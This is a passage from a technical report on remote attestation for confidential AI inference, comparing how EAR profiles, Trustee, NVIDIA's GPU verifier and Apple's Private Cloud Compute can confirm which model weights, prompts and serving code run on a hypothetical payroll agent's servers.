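| Runtime opaque | Protection of memory from outsiders | 2 | Payroll records during processing |
| Storage opaque | Protection of stored data from outsiders | 0 | Saved records |
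| Sourced data | Data from other systems | 0 | Answers from the tax server |

Oracle's example has the overall status "affirming", although it contains no claim about executables, configuration or files. If the company's gateway checked only the status, it could send payroll records to a genuine AMD machine whose software nobody had appraised. The gateway should require a favourable score in every category that matters to the company.

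No category is specifically for AI models, so the verifier has to place its findings by analogy. Weights fit "executables" fairly well, because that category also covers data objects in memory. But a single score would then cover both the serving code and the weights, so a warning would not show which had failed, and a score of 2 would not show which approved model was running.

A verifier can avoid the first problem by including separate appraisals of the weights and the prompt in the token. To avoid the second, it needs to add a claim with the model's digest and the name of whoever confirmed it. AR4SI also has negative scores for reasons the draft does not define, but a relying party can use them only if it knows the private meanings the verifier assigns to them.

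*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (2026) shows how such additions could work. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, designed the profile for confidential AI on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It has separate appraisals for the Intel processor, the guest operating system and the GPUs. It puts claims copied from the evidence in one container and the verifier's own findings in another. A "runtime" claim can also hold data generated inside the virtual machine.

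A host could put a model digest in that runtime data. The relying party would then see the digest in a signed result, but the signature would not mean that anyone had compared the digest with a reference value, because that container holds copied evidence. A digest that the verifier has confirmed should go with the verifier's findings instead.

The profile also assumes that GPUs do not exchange confidential data directly, for example over NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections. This would seriously restrict the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model, because its 140 GB of weights need at least two 80 GB GPUs, and GPUs that share a model usually exchange data directly. The host would have to use a slower path, a compressed model or a profile with different assumptions. The May 2026 revision of the draft expired on 22 November.

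Combining the hardware reports raises further problems. *Challenges of Remote Attestation for Confidential Computing (CC) Workloads* (Deshpande, 2026) gives the example of confidential model training on a CPU and several GPUs. There may be no single organisation with the knowledge or budget to verify every part, so Deshpande, like Messous and colleagues, suggests a lead verifier that delegates to specialists. EAR and AR4SI would then need changes to express how the appraised parts are connected. Otherwise, the company might receive favourable results for a processor and a GPU without knowing whether they belong to the same server.

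### Trustee

Confidential Containers is an open-source project for running containers (packaged applications) inside TEEs. Its verifier, Trustee, combines attestation with the release of secrets. NVIDIA's documentation describes three services that work together in Trustee: the Attestation Service checks evidence, the Reference Value Provider Service (RVPS) stores expected values, and the Key Broker Service releases passwords or decryption keys.

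Trustee applies two policies, according to *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) by kvant, a cloud company that builds on the software. An attestation policy determines how to compare the evidence with reference values. A resource policy then determines whether the result is good enough to release a particular secret. These correspond to the two policies in the RATS architecture, and Red Hat's *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee* presents Trustee's components as an implementation of the RATS model.

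The RVPS reads incoming files through extractors, small modules that each parse one format. The RVPS can store any kind of JSON value, according to Confidential Containers' *Reference Values*. Trustee can therefore use a CoRIM if the installation has an extractor for it, but CoRIM is not the service's native format. The values that the Attestation Service uses are usually just digests, which Confidential Containers calls "trust digests", but a CoRIM extractor would have to preserve more than these. If it dropped the signer's name, the policy could not require the model developer's confirmation instead of the host's.

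JSON is better suited to a list of permitted tools, which CoRIM cannot express directly. In Trustee, an administrator could store the list as one reference value and write the comparison in the attestation policy. The agent's software would still have to report its tools in evidence tied to the hardware, and another company's verifier could not apply the rule without the same policy.

Trustee can thus cover parts above the container image, but only if something inside the TEE measures them.

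Secret release is a partial substitute. A model developer can have Trustee release the decryption key for its weights only to approved serving code. With authenticated encryption, decryption fails if someone has altered the files, so the code can check that it has loaded the developer's weights. The payroll company still has to trust the code to load nothing else, and it still needs evidence of which key the server received.

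### NVIDIA's reference manifests

NVIDIA verifies its own hardware and runs a public service that distributes the expected values. According to IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, the ConnectX-7 network card was the only product in the service that used CoRIM in April 2025. The other products, including GPU drivers and GPU firmware, used SWID, the XML format from which CoSWID derives.

The GPU manifests come in two parts, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. The verifier checks their signatures and format, confirms that their versions match the GPU's, and compares the expected measurements with those in the GPU's signed report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 detailed claims in version 3.0 of the result, including claims about certificates, debug mode and secure boot. None identifies a container, a set of weights or a prompt. The "hwmodel" claim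 refers to the model of GPU.

The CoRIM for the network card contains one reference values triple with five measurements, four of them SHA-512 digests. The triple's environment gives only the vendor, "NVIDIA", with no product name or class identifier. The product appears only in the identifiers of the surrounding CoRIM and CoMID, so a verifier cannot select triples by product. An AI company would cause the same problem if it gave only its own name as the environment for ten different models.

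The manifest also has no profile, and it puts the address of the signer's certificate in the dependent-rims field, which verifiers may ignore. The IETF page recommends including the certificate chain in the signature's header instead. NVIDIA's service sends no instructions on how long clients may cache a manifest, so each client has to choose a duration itself.

NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the company's networking CoRIMs as statements about hardware and firmware that follow revision 6 of the format. Revision 7 removed two outer markers that these files contain. NVIDIA generates the files with Veraison's libraries, but as of July 2025, users needed a compatibility version of cocli to read them.

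NVIDIA checks only its own devices, so another verifier has to check the processor. Intel's Trust Authority service combines the two checks by verifying the TDX report itself, forwarding the GPU evidence to NVIDIA and including NVIDIA's signed result in its own. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Trust Authority issues no result, and the payroll company would have to stop sending records or accept a weaker check.

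| | Veraison | Trustee | NVIDIA's GPU verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of reference values | CoRIM | JSON values, through extractors | SWID manifests |
| Accepts CoRIM | Yes, with a plugin for the scheme | With a suitable extractor | GPU manifests use SWID |
| Usual coverage | Hardware, firmware and launch state | Claims in the TEE's hardware evidence | GPU firmware and driver |
| Checking model weights | Combined measurement, or new code | Measurement inside the TEE and a policy | No claim for them |

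### Private inference without CoRIM

Confident Security, a private inference company, uses NVIDIA's service to verify its GPUs. *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch* announced the company's library for collecting evidence from H100 and Blackwell GPUs and the switches that connect them. NVIDIA's remote verifier then appraises that evidence. The company does not have to publish reference values for this part of the system because NVIDIA supplies them. A customer still needs expected values for everything above the driver, including the serving code and the model.

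Apple's Private Cloud Compute processes some AI requests from customers' devices. Apple records the measurements of each server software release in a public, append-only log and publishes the software images for researchers to inspect. A customer's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurements appear in the log, which makes it hard for Apple to run a special release for one customer without leaving a public record.

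Apple can manage without a format like CoRIM because it designs the servers, writes the software and controls the devices that check them. The devices mainly need to check whether a measurement is in Apple's log. The payroll agent has several suppliers, so the company also needs to know who approved each digest and for which component.

Published tests give limited guidance on how these verifiers would handle such an agent. Sokolov's test of Veraison did not measure a model's weights, and the demonstration of cover used a stored token. Neither test involved a GPU server, a 30-shard model or an agent with several suppliers. Comparing a few dozen digests should take negligible time, so the company's own trial should focus on mismatched names, incompatible CoRIM revisions and remote services that do not respond, which are more likely to cause failures.
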